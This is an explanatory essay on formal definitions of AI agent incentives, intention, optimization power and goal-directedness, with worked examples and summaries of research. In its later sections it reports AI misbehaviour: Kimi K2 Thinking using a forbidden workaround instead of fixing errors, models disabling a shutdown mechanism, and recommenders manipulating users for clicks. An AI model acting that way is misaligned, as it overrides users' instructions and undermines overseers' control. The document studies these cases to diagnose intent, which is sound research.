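Everitt and colleagues call the new concept a refinement of value of control. This is true at the level of graphs, because any variable other than the decision that could carry an incentive could also have value of control. But in a particular model, a variable can have either without the other, because value of control depends on what the agent would gain from extra control, while the incentive depends on how the agent benefits from the control it already has. In this example, the user's state of mind has no value of control because the recommender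 already achieves the best combination in the table.

The printed definition doesn't specify which d to use, but it must mean that at least one d makes a difference. If every d had to make a difference, no variable would ever carry an incentive, because one possible d is the decision the agent actually makes, and setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. The 2020 version states the "at least one" condition, and one of the proofs in the 2021 paper works by choosing a particular d. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) restates the definition with the same gap.

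### What the graph can show

The graph alone can often rule out an incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a path of arrows from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. In the recommender's graph, arrows run from the post to the user's later opinion and from that opinion to the click, so the graph admits an incentive on the later opinion. It doesn't admit one on the user's original opinion, because no path of arrows leads there from the decision.

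Half of the proof is straightforward. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X would have the same value under any d. If no path leads from X to a utility, then changing X doesn't affect the agent's utility. In both cases the two expected utilities are equal.

For the other half, Everitt and colleagues take any graph with such a path and build a model that has the incentive. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under the decision 0, the utility would be 0.

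A graph therefore "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it, even if others don't. For example, if agitation had no effect on clicks, both columns of the table would be the same. The recommender's graph could still include an arrow from state of mind to clicks, but the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on the user's state of mind.

This distinction is easy to lose when applying the theorem. *MONA* (2025) describes a method of training an agent step by step, using immediate rewards and an overseer's approval instead of later rewards. Its incentive analysis uses the 2021 criterion unchanged. According to its theorem, an agent trained this way has a control incentive on the state its action leads to and on the rewards for that step, but not on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive on all of them.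 The absence of later incentives follows from the graph, but the graph shows only that the other incentives are possible. This matters little for safety, because the method's advantage comes from removing the later incentives, which the graph rules out.

### Debbie's two circuits

Everitt and colleagues don't discuss a case like Debbie's, but we can write one as a model of the kind they use. Debbie's decision is whether to press A, B or C. Pressing A closes one circuit, pressing B closes another, and pressing C closes neither. Her utility is 1 if at least one circuit is closed and 0 otherwise. Pressing A, pressing B, and choosing between them at random are all optimal policies.

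To test each variable, we can set it to the value it would have if she pressed C:

| What we set to its value under C | Utility if she presses A | Utility if she presses B | Incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's circuit | 0 | 1 | No |
| B's circuit | 1 | 0 | No |
| "Some circuit is closed" | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Both circuits together | 0 | 0 | Yes |

If Debbie presses A, she would lose everything if A's circuit were opened. But if she presses B, A's circuit is already open, and closing it too wouldn't help her. A's circuit makes no difference under this optimal policy, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The same is true of B's circuit when she presses A.

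The third row of the table requires an extra variable, which records whether either circuit is closed. This variable does carry an incentive, because it makes a difference under every optimal policy. But adding it doesn't change the buttons or the wiring. Whether the analysis finds an incentive between Debbie's decision and her utility therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Carey extends the 2021 paper's concepts to sets of variables, which helps with redundant circuits. If X is the pair of circuits, there is an instrumental control incentive on X, even though there is none on either circuit alone. But someone has to think of testing the pair, and a system with many redundant parts has a very large number of possible sets.

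The phrase "all optimal policies" works much like a necessity condition. On the necessity account, Debbie has no reason to press A because B would work just as well, and A's circuit carries no incentive for a similar reason. But the incentive requires only that a variable be needed for doing as well as possible, not for reaching the goal. Suppose pressing A lowers Debbie's utility by 0.01. Pressing B is now her only optimal policy, and opening B's circuit while she presses B would lower her utility from 1 to 0. B's circuit therefore carries an incentive, even though she could still get 0.99 by pressing A. A's circuit carries none, because closing it while she presses B would change nothing. A reduction of one millionth would lead to the same verdicts.

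The requirement that a difference hold under all optimal policies resembles a choice that Everitt and colleagues explain in their discussion of fairness. In their example, a university uses an algorithm to predict applicants' grades. Some optimal way of predicting grades may treat applicants differently because of their race, but Everitt and colleagues count this unfairness as incentivised only if every optimal way does so. The requirement seems reasonable in Debbie's case, since nothing about her goal favours A's circuit in particular.

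The lack of an instrumental control incentive is less reassuring for the recommender that could show comedy, drama or addictive posts, because an agent without such an incentive in the model may still manipulate people. With a comedy fan, the recommender faces Debbie's choice again, because comedy and addictive posts would both get the click and drama posts wouldn't. It has no instrumental control incentive on the user's temptation, because it could get the click by matching the user's taste instead. But showing everyone addictive posts is still optimal, so a recommender trained to maximise clicks might well do it.

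The graph is more informative here. It contains a path from the post through temptation to the click, so it admits an incentive on temptation. Without that path, the recommender couldn't get clicks through temptation under any policy, optimal or not. The result also changes if the recommender doesn't know users' tastes. There is then an incentive on temptation, because the recommender has to use addictive posts to do as well as possible.

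How we fill in the missing d also matters when an agent has several optimal policies. Suppose an agent schedules a meeting for nine or ten o'clock, and its choice goes into two colleagues' diaries. Its utility is 1 if they arrive at the same time and 0 otherwise. They will arrive together whichever time it chooses, so both choices are optimal. But changing one diary to ten would ruin the meeting if the agent had chosen nine, while changing it to nine would do so if the agent had chosen ten.

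The 2020 wording allows a different d for each optimal policy, so there is an instrumental control incentive on each diary. If the same d has to work for every optimal policy, there is no incentive on either diary, because changing a diary to ten makes no difference when the agent has already chosen ten. It seems odd to find an incentive when nothing the agent can do affects its utility, which is some reason to prefer the stricter reading.

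### Effects the agent would rather avoid

The definition requires the two expected utilities to differ, but either can be higher. Suppose an agent can work or rest. Working gives the agent 10 units of utility but makes noise, which subtracts 3. Resting gives it 0 and makes no noise. The agent works, because 10 − 3 = 7 is greater than 0.

If the agent worked and got paid, but the noise had the value it would have had if the agent had rested, the agent's utility would be 10 instead of 7. Noise therefore carries an instrumental control incentive, even though the agent would prefer silence and isn't working in order to make noise. The agent's pay also carries one, because without it, utility would be −3. The definition doesn't distinguish effects the agent is trying to bring about from side effects it tolerates.

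Everitt and colleagues do exclude some side effects. A variable that has no influence on utility carries no incentive, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way. This doesn't exclude the noise, because the noise reduces the agent's utility. The noise also fits their informal explanation of the definition, roughly that an incentive exists if the agent would care how its decision affected X, supposing it could choose that effect separately from its other effects. The working agent would care, since it would choose silence. But Everitt and colleagues also describe control of X as a tool for achieving utility, and it is hard to see the noise as a tool for anything.

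We could fix this by requiring that giving X its value under d would make the agent *worse* off. The noise then carries no incentive, but the pay still does. If the agent had chosen a quiet machine over an equally productive loud one, noise would carry an incentive too, which seems right because the agent would be keeping the noise down. This version would also be closer to the philosophers' accounts of promotion, because it requires the effect of the agent's decision through X to be better than that of at least one alternative. Elson's baseline, the worst available option, works similarly.

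Designers may still prefer the original version. The working agent would gain from anything that let it work without the noise. If noise is bad for the agent because the neighbours complain, it would also gain from blocking their complaints. The model doesn't include that option, but the real environment might, so designers benefit from knowing that the agent isn't indifferent to noise.

### Removing an incentive

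The graphical criterion also suggests that designers can remove an incentive by breaking the path. It may be impossible to stop posts from affecting users' opinions, but designers can change what the recommender gets rewarded for. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts, based on the user's original opinions. Changing a user's opinions would then not affect its score. The predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts on users' opinions, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the separate model to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

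Carey and colleagues warn that removing an incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an agent with an incentive on the proxy might make much the same decisions as before. The approach also requires designers to know the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it sounds, because many of the relationships follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. They acknowledge, however, that the diagrams struggle with relationships that change over time. The need for causal knowledge may be unavoidable, since some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, according to Everitt, Fox and colleagues in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

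Farquhar and colleagues turn the idea of breaking a path into a general training method. They are concerned with what they call delicate parts of the environment, such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to specify which beliefs an agent should encourage, and easy for an agent to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Their solution is a path-specific objective, which gives an agent credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part:

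score of an action = utility if the agent took that action but the delicate part were as it would be under a default action

This uses the same nested counterfactual as the definition of an incentive, with the default action in the place of d.

In the main example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to clear the path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person would stay put. On that assumption, pushing achieves nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it adapts to changes in the person's position but has no incentive to cause them.

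The default action is a baseline that designers can choose to suit their purposes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using a policy that people already trust. If that policy is too hard to simulate, designers can estimate how the delicate part would normally develop, or hold it fixed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating users' preferences as delicate. Each option made preferences drift less than ordinary training did, without much loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition they call stability and consider hard to prove.

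The proposal to reward predicted clicks has the same limitation. The graph still has an arrow from the posts to the user's opinion, as noted in the online discussion of *Counterfactual control incentives*, so the recommender may change opinions as a side effect. Carey's thesis introduces a broader concept, the impact incentive, which covers predictable side effects as well as everything that carries an instrumental control incentive. If noise did not reduce the working agent's utility, the noise would carry an impact incentive but not an instrumental control incentive. If it does reduce the agent's utility, the noise carries both, and so does the agent's pay, although only the pay explains why the agent works.

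## Formal definitions of what an agent intends

Ward and colleagues identify which effects an agent intends by asking what it would do if those effects were guaranteed regardless of its actions. Suppose Alice waters her plants, which makes them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so by this test she intends to make them grow.

Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent.

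### Bob's garage

In the main example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance. He knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't care about the car. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to him and the fire costs him 4, so that burning the garage is worth 6. We can then guarantee various outcomes and see how good it would be for him not to start a fire:

| Guaranteed without a fire | Value to Bob of not starting one |
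|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The payment | 10 |
| The destruction of Alice's car | 0 |
| The payment and the destruction of the car | 10 |

If the payment is guaranteed, leaving the garage alone is better than burning it, so Bob intends to collect the insurance. Guaranteeing that the car is destroyed makes no difference, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The last row also reaches 10, but only because of the payment, so the definition has to exclude outcomes that add nothing.

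The full definition also allows for chance. A setting is one way in which everything random in the model could turn out. An agent that follows a policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if:

1. the outcome belongs to some collection of outcomes, each with a list of settings in which we guarantee it, and the lists for the outcomes in question include this setting;
2. the reference set contains an alternative policy π̂ such that

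   expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with the collection guaranteed; and

3. the inequality fails if we drop any of the outcomes or settings from the collection.

Guaranteeing an outcome means setting a variable to the value it would have had under π. The reference set contains policies the agent could have followed instead of π.

The definition uses collections because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to end up on the charity's mailing list, which also happens. The third condition excludes this outcome because keeping the money would be no more attractive if she were guaranteed to end up on the list anyway.

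The settings matter when the recommender shows everyone addictive posts. Showing everyone comedy instead would be just as good if drama fans were guaranteed to click too. Guaranteeing clicks from comedy fans would add nothing, so compared with this alternative, the recommender intentionally causes clicks only from drama fans.

The definition also gives the right answer about the noisy worker. Working is worth 7 to the worker and resting is worth 0. Resting would be worth 10, more than working, if the pay were guaranteed, but −3 if the noise were guaranteed. The worker therefore intends to get paid and doesn't intend to make noise.

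### Choosing the alternatives

Ward and colleagues took the reference set from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In one of its examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents instead. If we compare his choice with having no job, he intends to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

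The reference set is therefore a contrast class. On this definition, an agent intends something by doing one thing *rather than* another, just as contrastivists think reasons favour one thing rather than another.

Suppose Debbie presses A. Buttons A and B both get her what she wants, and C doesn't:

| Alternative | Its utility | Its utility if success is guaranteed | Does Debbie intend to succeed? |
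|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |

B is already as good as A without any guarantee, so the smallest collection that satisfies the inequality is empty. Debbie therefore intends nothing by pressing A rather than B. When the alternative is C, she intends to succeed and to close A's circuit, although there is no instrumental control incentive on that circuit. The two definitions differ here because an incentive has to exist under every optimal policy, whereas an intention depends on the policy the agent follows.

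If the reference set contains both B and C, what Debbie intends depends on how we read the third condition. The proofs in Ward and colleagues' appendix keep a single alternative fixed, so a collection needs to be minimal only for that alternative. On that reading, having C in the set is enough for Debbie to intend to succeed, whether or not B is also there. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare an action with the best alternative in the whole set. B is as good as A, so under their definition Debbie intends nothing.

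Judging each alternative separately also solves a problem that led Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner to restrict the reference set in the first place. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and clinic he supports at 1, and running either of two programmes costs him 1:

- Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, which is worth 8.
- Programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, which is worth 6.
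- Doing nothing is worth 0.

Daniel chooses the first programme, and he seems to intend to support both schools and clinics. But if the five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. With both alternatives in the set, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that he intends to support only the schools. They avoid this by comparing his choice only with doing nothing. We can leave the second programme in the set if we judge each alternative separately. Doing nothing would be at least as good as the first programme only if both the schools and the clinics were guaranteed, because five schools or four clinics alone would be worth less than 8.

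The disadvantage is that adding alternatives to the reference set can then create intentions but never remove them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who sits at home when he could have shot Tom. If he would rather Tom lived, and the reference set includes shooting Tom, then under the definition he intentionally keeps Tom alive by staying home. Elson's baseline, the worst available option, similarly gave people a great many reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including a default action, such as doing nothing, and sometimes what society considers the moral choice, but they accept that people may disagree about which alternatives are appropriate.

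The choice of comparison is especially important for the recommender. Showing everyone addictive posts involves no intention when compared with matching each user's taste, because both policies get every click. But someone who complains that the recommender manipulated people when it could have helped them cares most about this comparison.

### Outcomes the agent can't affect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first define intending to *affect* a variable, and then intending a particular value of it. To intend a value, the agent must intend to affect the variable, and the value must be the best of those the agent considers possible. Under these definitions, a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends survival rather than death.

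Ward and colleagues object that the agent may be unable to bring about the best possible value. Suppose the recommender maximises viewing time, and it gets the most from users who fall asleep with the app running. Nothing it shows affects who falls asleep, but on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intends only the viewing by people who are asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition reverses this because it considers each setting separately. If a user would fall asleep whatever the recommender did, guaranteeing that user's viewing wouldn't improve any alternative, so the recommender doesn't intend it.

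More generally, they prove that if an outcome would occur in some setting under every policy, the agent never intentionally causes it in that setting. This agrees with Lin and Fischer's view that nobody can promote what is already certain. An agent can still intentionally cause an outcome that was very unlikely beforehand. Rhys intentionally causes his win if one of his raffle tickets comes up, because he wouldn't have won without it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought it more natural to say that someone like Rhys *hopes* to win, which seems right as a point about English.

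The revised definition still has another problem. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies for an exam, which lowers her utility by 1. She values good grades at 10 and the job they will get her at 10, so studying is worth 19. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get the job too, and not studying would be worth 20, so she wouldn't study. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10, so she would still study. The smallest sufficient collection therefore contains only the grades, and under the definition she doesn't intend to get the job, though she would have studied for the job alone.

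Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. She then intends to get the job, although nothing about her has changed. Debbie's circuits raised a similar problem for incentives.

### The agent's model of the world

Julie, who doesn't know about Black, is a harder case. She intentionally causes her success if the model represents only what she believes, but not if it includes Black.

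Ward and colleagues base their main definition, subjective intention, on the agent's own model. They illustrate it with Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian.

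Judging Julie's intention by her own model seems right, even if she had no objective reason to press the button. But this requires the agent to have a model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses systems that learn which actions have earned rewards without learning to predict what those actions do. Training makes such a system more likely to repeat an action that led to a rewarded outcome, which is a little like coming to believe that the action works. But "belief" may be too strong a word, since the system can't determine whether the outcome is possible from its current state.

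In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it was a useful predictor. This is some support for treating those models as having beliefs, though the definition requires a whole causal model, not just one degree of belief.

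### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Since it is hard to inspect an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Instead of comparing utilities, it says that an agent intends an outcome if the agent changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. As before, the collection of guaranteed outcomes must be as small as possible. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility function, but does need a correct model of the agent's environment.

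Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if:

1. the agent has an optimal policy under every intervention on its environment, and
2. it picks a policy over an alternative only if the policy is strictly better.

The second premise excludes ties. Taken literally, it implies that Debbie can't press A or B, because neither is better than the other. The proof uses a weaker version, in which the agent switches to an alternative, called the "baseline policy" in the appendix, when a guarantee makes that alternative exactly as good as the agent's own policy. The agent therefore needs a default to return to whenever it has nothing to gain.

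Such ties are common. Bob would stop burning his garage if the payment were guaranteed, because he loses something in the fire. But the recommender loses nothing by showing posts, so if clicks were guaranteed, all its policies would be equally good and it might keep showing addictive posts. The behavioural definition would then imply that it had never intended to get clicks, while the subjective definition could still imply that it had.

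The two definitions are easy to conflate. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts Ward and colleagues' account, first asks whether guaranteeing the outcome would make an alternative "equally preferable". It then restates this in practical terms as whether the agent would have chosen differently. These two questions may have different answers for an indifferent agent.

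Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on two systems that are now old. One was an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was in front of it, which suggests that it did intend to get the coin.

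The other system was GPT-4, which Ward and colleagues told to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple. But one translation test seems to have given the wrong result. They suggest that the sentence they added to the prompt may have changed GPT-4's understanding of the situation, or which of its goals mattered more, instead of only guaranteeing an outcome.

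Recent experiments confirm that this difficulty is serious. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes interrupting a model at 240 points in its reasoning about its next move on a grid and adding a sentence. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move 9.6% of the time. If we count every change of behaviour as a sign of intention, we will find intentions that don't exist. Even when the model was at least 95% likely to make a particular move, a sentence stating that its second choice was correct changed its preferred move in 62.5% of cases, so editing a prompt can evidently override a preference as well as reveal one.

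One solution is to predict which changes should matter. The tests in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) make a model choose from six actions. A model passes if its action changes as predicted when the decisive consideration changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

*Model Incrimination* (2026) applies similar reasoning to behaviour that looks malicious. The researchers looked for possible motives in a model's written reasoning and then changed its environment to test them. Their companion post, *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, describes a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library. Old errors in the library blocked the commit, and in 13% of runs Kimi used a forbidden workaround instead of fixing them.

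If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that it was avoiding the work. The first test resembles guaranteeing the saved effort, except that the researchers varied the effort gradually, which makes a chance result less likely.

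They found no substantial evidence that Kimi knew it was acting against the user's wishes. After taking a shortcut, Kimi was no more likely to choose a narrow review that would miss it than it was after fixing the errors. But Kimi may have recognised the test or failed to understand it.

The same post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had an innocent explanation. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. They stopped doing this once the researchers made clear that the instruction took priority over finishing the problems. The models had apparently been confused about what to do, so an observer who assumed they understood the instructions would have inferred the wrong intention.

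*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, help predict how an edit to a prompt will change the model's behaviour. Automated investigators with the tools did no better than investigators that only read the transcript. In one example, a model failed to mention that a file was missing. Without a rule telling it to respond with "no other text", the model did mention the missing file, so it was apparently following the rule and not trying to hide anything.

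In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria (purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence) and averaging the scores. They haven't yet tried this on real systems. The method might help regulators decide how closely to supervise a system, but they couldn't tell from a high score what the system was trying to do.

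### The intention quotient

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure how much evidence a policy gives of an intention to reach some goal. Let P be the probability that the policy reaches the goal, and let P_max and P_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy could achieve. Then:

agency = P_max − P_min

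intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient runs from 0 for the least effective policy to 1 for the most effective. Agency measures how much the agent's choices matter, and therefore how much confidence we can place in the quotient. The combined score for several situations is an average of their quotients that gives more weight to situations with more agency.

For Bertie, the marathon runner, the quotient for sporadic training is (.2 − .001) / (.95 − .001), or about .21. The numerator is the same difference that Bedke used to weigh reasons. The quotient also handles ties, since Debbie scores 1 whether she presses A or B. In a model that includes Black, Julie has no agency, so her quotient is undefined.

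Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, illustrates the method with a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient for hitting the pedestrian was .73, but its agency was only .18, so the crash was weak evidence of what it was trying to do. He then generated 20 variations, for example with better visibility or a less slippery road. Across these and the original, the quotient was .84 and the agency about .5, which met the thresholds he had set for evidence of intention.

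He also compared three driving policies, all of which he had designed himself:

| Driver | Scenarios analysed | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian when it can | 21 | .86 | .52 |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | .53 | .64 |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | .14 | .50 |

The method ranks the drivers as Cano Córdoba intended, but it handles side effects poorly. Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, which would be safe if he left the garage alone, so he gets a quotient of 1 for destroying it. We could avoid this by comparing only policies under which Bob collects the insurance. If all of these involve the fire, Bob has no agency over the car, and there is no evidence that he meant to destroy it. Cano Córdoba allows such restrictions, and in the driving example he excludes cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The set of policies then has much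 the same role as Ward and colleagues' reference set.

The quotient also ignores the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and therefore speeds in slow areas. The car scores as though it intended to speed there, even if it is only trying to drive as fast as the law allows. He argues that the score is still useful for deciding who is accountable, because the danger to other road users is the same. But it wouldn't help much in predicting whether the car would slow down if someone fixed its sign reader, since that depends on whether the car was trying to obey the limit or to speed.

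## Measures of optimization and goal-directedness

The intention quotient compares an agent's result with the best and worst it could have achieved. Other measures compare the result with what would be expected by chance. An outcome that would rarely happen by chance gives some reason to think the agent was aiming for it.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turns this idea into a number. We need to know how the agent ranks the possible outcomes, but not how much better it considers one than another. We count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached and divide by the total:

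optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes)

Suppose a panel has ten up-down switches, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. Ana only cares about opening a door, and four of the settings open it. If she succeeds, four of the 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as hers. This share is 1/256, so her optimization power is 8 bits. Each extra bit means that the target was half as large.

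Counting outcomes in this way treats them all as equally likely. But suppose the switches are on springs and, if nobody touches them, settle into one of the four good settings half the time, which makes Ana's success much less remarkable. Yudkowsky allows for this by weighting outcomes by their probability "in the absence of optimization", which gives Ana −log₂(½) = 1 bit. She wanted the same thing as before and got it, so the 7-bit drop comes entirely from the change in baseline.

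It isn't always clear what to remove from the baseline. Suppose Julie gets what she wants by pressing a button, but Black would have secured the same result if she hadn't. If we remove only Julie, her success was certain anyway, and her score is −log₂(1) = 0. If we remove Black as well, her success may have been very unlikely, in which case the score is high. Yudkowsky imagines that there are no optimizers, which suggests removing both. The score then measures how much optimization there was in total, but not how much of it was Julie's.

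One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks of writing ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must encode a pleasant song. Many more sequences qualify, so success scores lower. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, while writing a song seems to take more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the pattern at once, and that it would be harder than the second for a random search that learned only whether each sequence passed. This seems right, but it means the measure depends on how few sequences qualify, not on the skill or effort needed to find one.

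Another reader pointed out that an improbable success can be evidence against an optimizer. A 10-bit outcome has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being matched or beaten by accident. But if any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, we should conclude that there wasn't one. We therefore have to compare how likely the outcome is with an optimizer and without one.

We also need some independent idea of what the agent wants. Otherwise, any sequence of thirty coin tosses could count as 30 bits of optimization, because some conceivable mind would have wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that supposing a goal must help us describe later events more briefly than we could without it. For example, if a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads doesn't shorten the description.

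Optimization power uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it gives the same score for reaching the second best of three outcomes whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. We might prefer a measure that uses utilities. Such a measure should give the same result if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number, because neither change affects which risks the agent would take. It also shouldn't depend on outcomes that can't happen.

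These requirements are hard to satisfy together. We could try replacing the share of outcomes with a share of expected utility, measuring each utility from the worst outcome. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and the agent reaches the best one. That outcome contributes 2 out of a total of 3, so the score is −log₂(2/3), or about 0.58 bits. Now add a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. Measured from this new worst outcome, the original utilities become 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002. The best outcome now contributes almost exactly a third, and the score rises to about 1.58 bits. The ranking alone would give almost the same score, so adding an impossible outcome has made the sizes of the original utilities almost irrelevant. A different measure might still meet all the requirements.

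### Returning to the target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition does not use a baseline distribution.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess partway through, the program still arrives at the right answer. Similarly, if someone removes some walls from a half-built house overnight, the builders put them back. Billiard balls don't form an optimizing system, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

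Flint doesn't require one part of a system to do the optimizing. A tree cut off at the base still grows towards its full size, but no separate part directs its growth. This helps with two examples that Daniel Filan raised as problems for definitions of optimization. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small region, and a liver helps its owner make money, but neither seems to be an optimizer. Flint replies that the bottle and cap are not an optimizing system, because water that gets out doesn't go back in. He says the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, but asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

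This definition mainly measures robustness. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point, but a barrier would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier too, so it optimizes more strongly. Without a barrier, the robot adds almost nothing to optimization power, because anyone who knows about gravity already expects the ball to reach the bottom. Conversely, if Ana flicked the switches at random and happened to open the door, the outcome would count as 8 bits of optimization power, but she might have no tendency to open it again.

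Probability matters only indirectly, because the target set must be small compared with the basin. Flint doesn't specify how small, so it is unclear whether a system that reliably avoided just one configuration would qualify. Fit, the degree to which the world matches a goal, matters even less, since a configuration is either in the target set or outside it. Flint makes an exception for the person making money, whose target has no upper limit.

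Success can also become more robust while becoming less improbable. Debbie has two buttons that work, so she is more likely to succeed by accident and her optimization power is lower. But her success is more robust, because she can press B if someone disables A. Black makes Julie's success more robust in the same way. Flint's definition can count Julie and Black together as an optimizing system, but it doesn't determine whether Julie's pressing the button promoted anything.

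Flint also asks whether a microscopic change to a system could give it a different target. Changing a few memory cells might make a robot carry a vase somewhere else, but no such change would make a ball roll to a different place. This property is closer to the ordinary idea of having a goal, since we can usually imagine an agent with the same abilities wanting something else.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

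The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

They start with a utility function that the agent might have. For each level of expected utility that the agent could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. These policies describe how agents with that goal might behave at every level of competence, with as few other assumptions as possible. They then take whichever policy best predicts the agent's actual behaviour and compare it with choosing uniformly at random. For a single decision:

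score = average of [log₂(probability of the agent's action on the best prediction) − log₂(probability of that action at random)]

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, it scores log₂(1) − log₂(½) = 1 bit. If it does so 80% of the time, it scores about 0.28 bits. (They use natural logarithms, which make these scores 0.69 and 0.19.) A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because failing every time is as unlikely to be an accident as succeeding every time. To tell the two apart, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

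MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utilities doesn't change this measure. Outcomes that no action can bring about don't affect it either. But it measures how predictable an agent's choices are given a goal, not how far the agent pushed the world towards that goal.

The score depends heavily on the available options. Suppose Debbie always presses button A, and button B would work equally well. The most random policy that is certain to succeed presses each with probability ½. With three buttons in total, her score is log₂(½) − log₂(⅓) = log₂(1.5). With ten, it is log₂(½) − log₂(1/10) = log₂(5).

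| Buttons | Buttons that work | Chance of success at random | Debbie's score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A only | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | A and B | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 10 | A and B | 1/5 | 2.32 |

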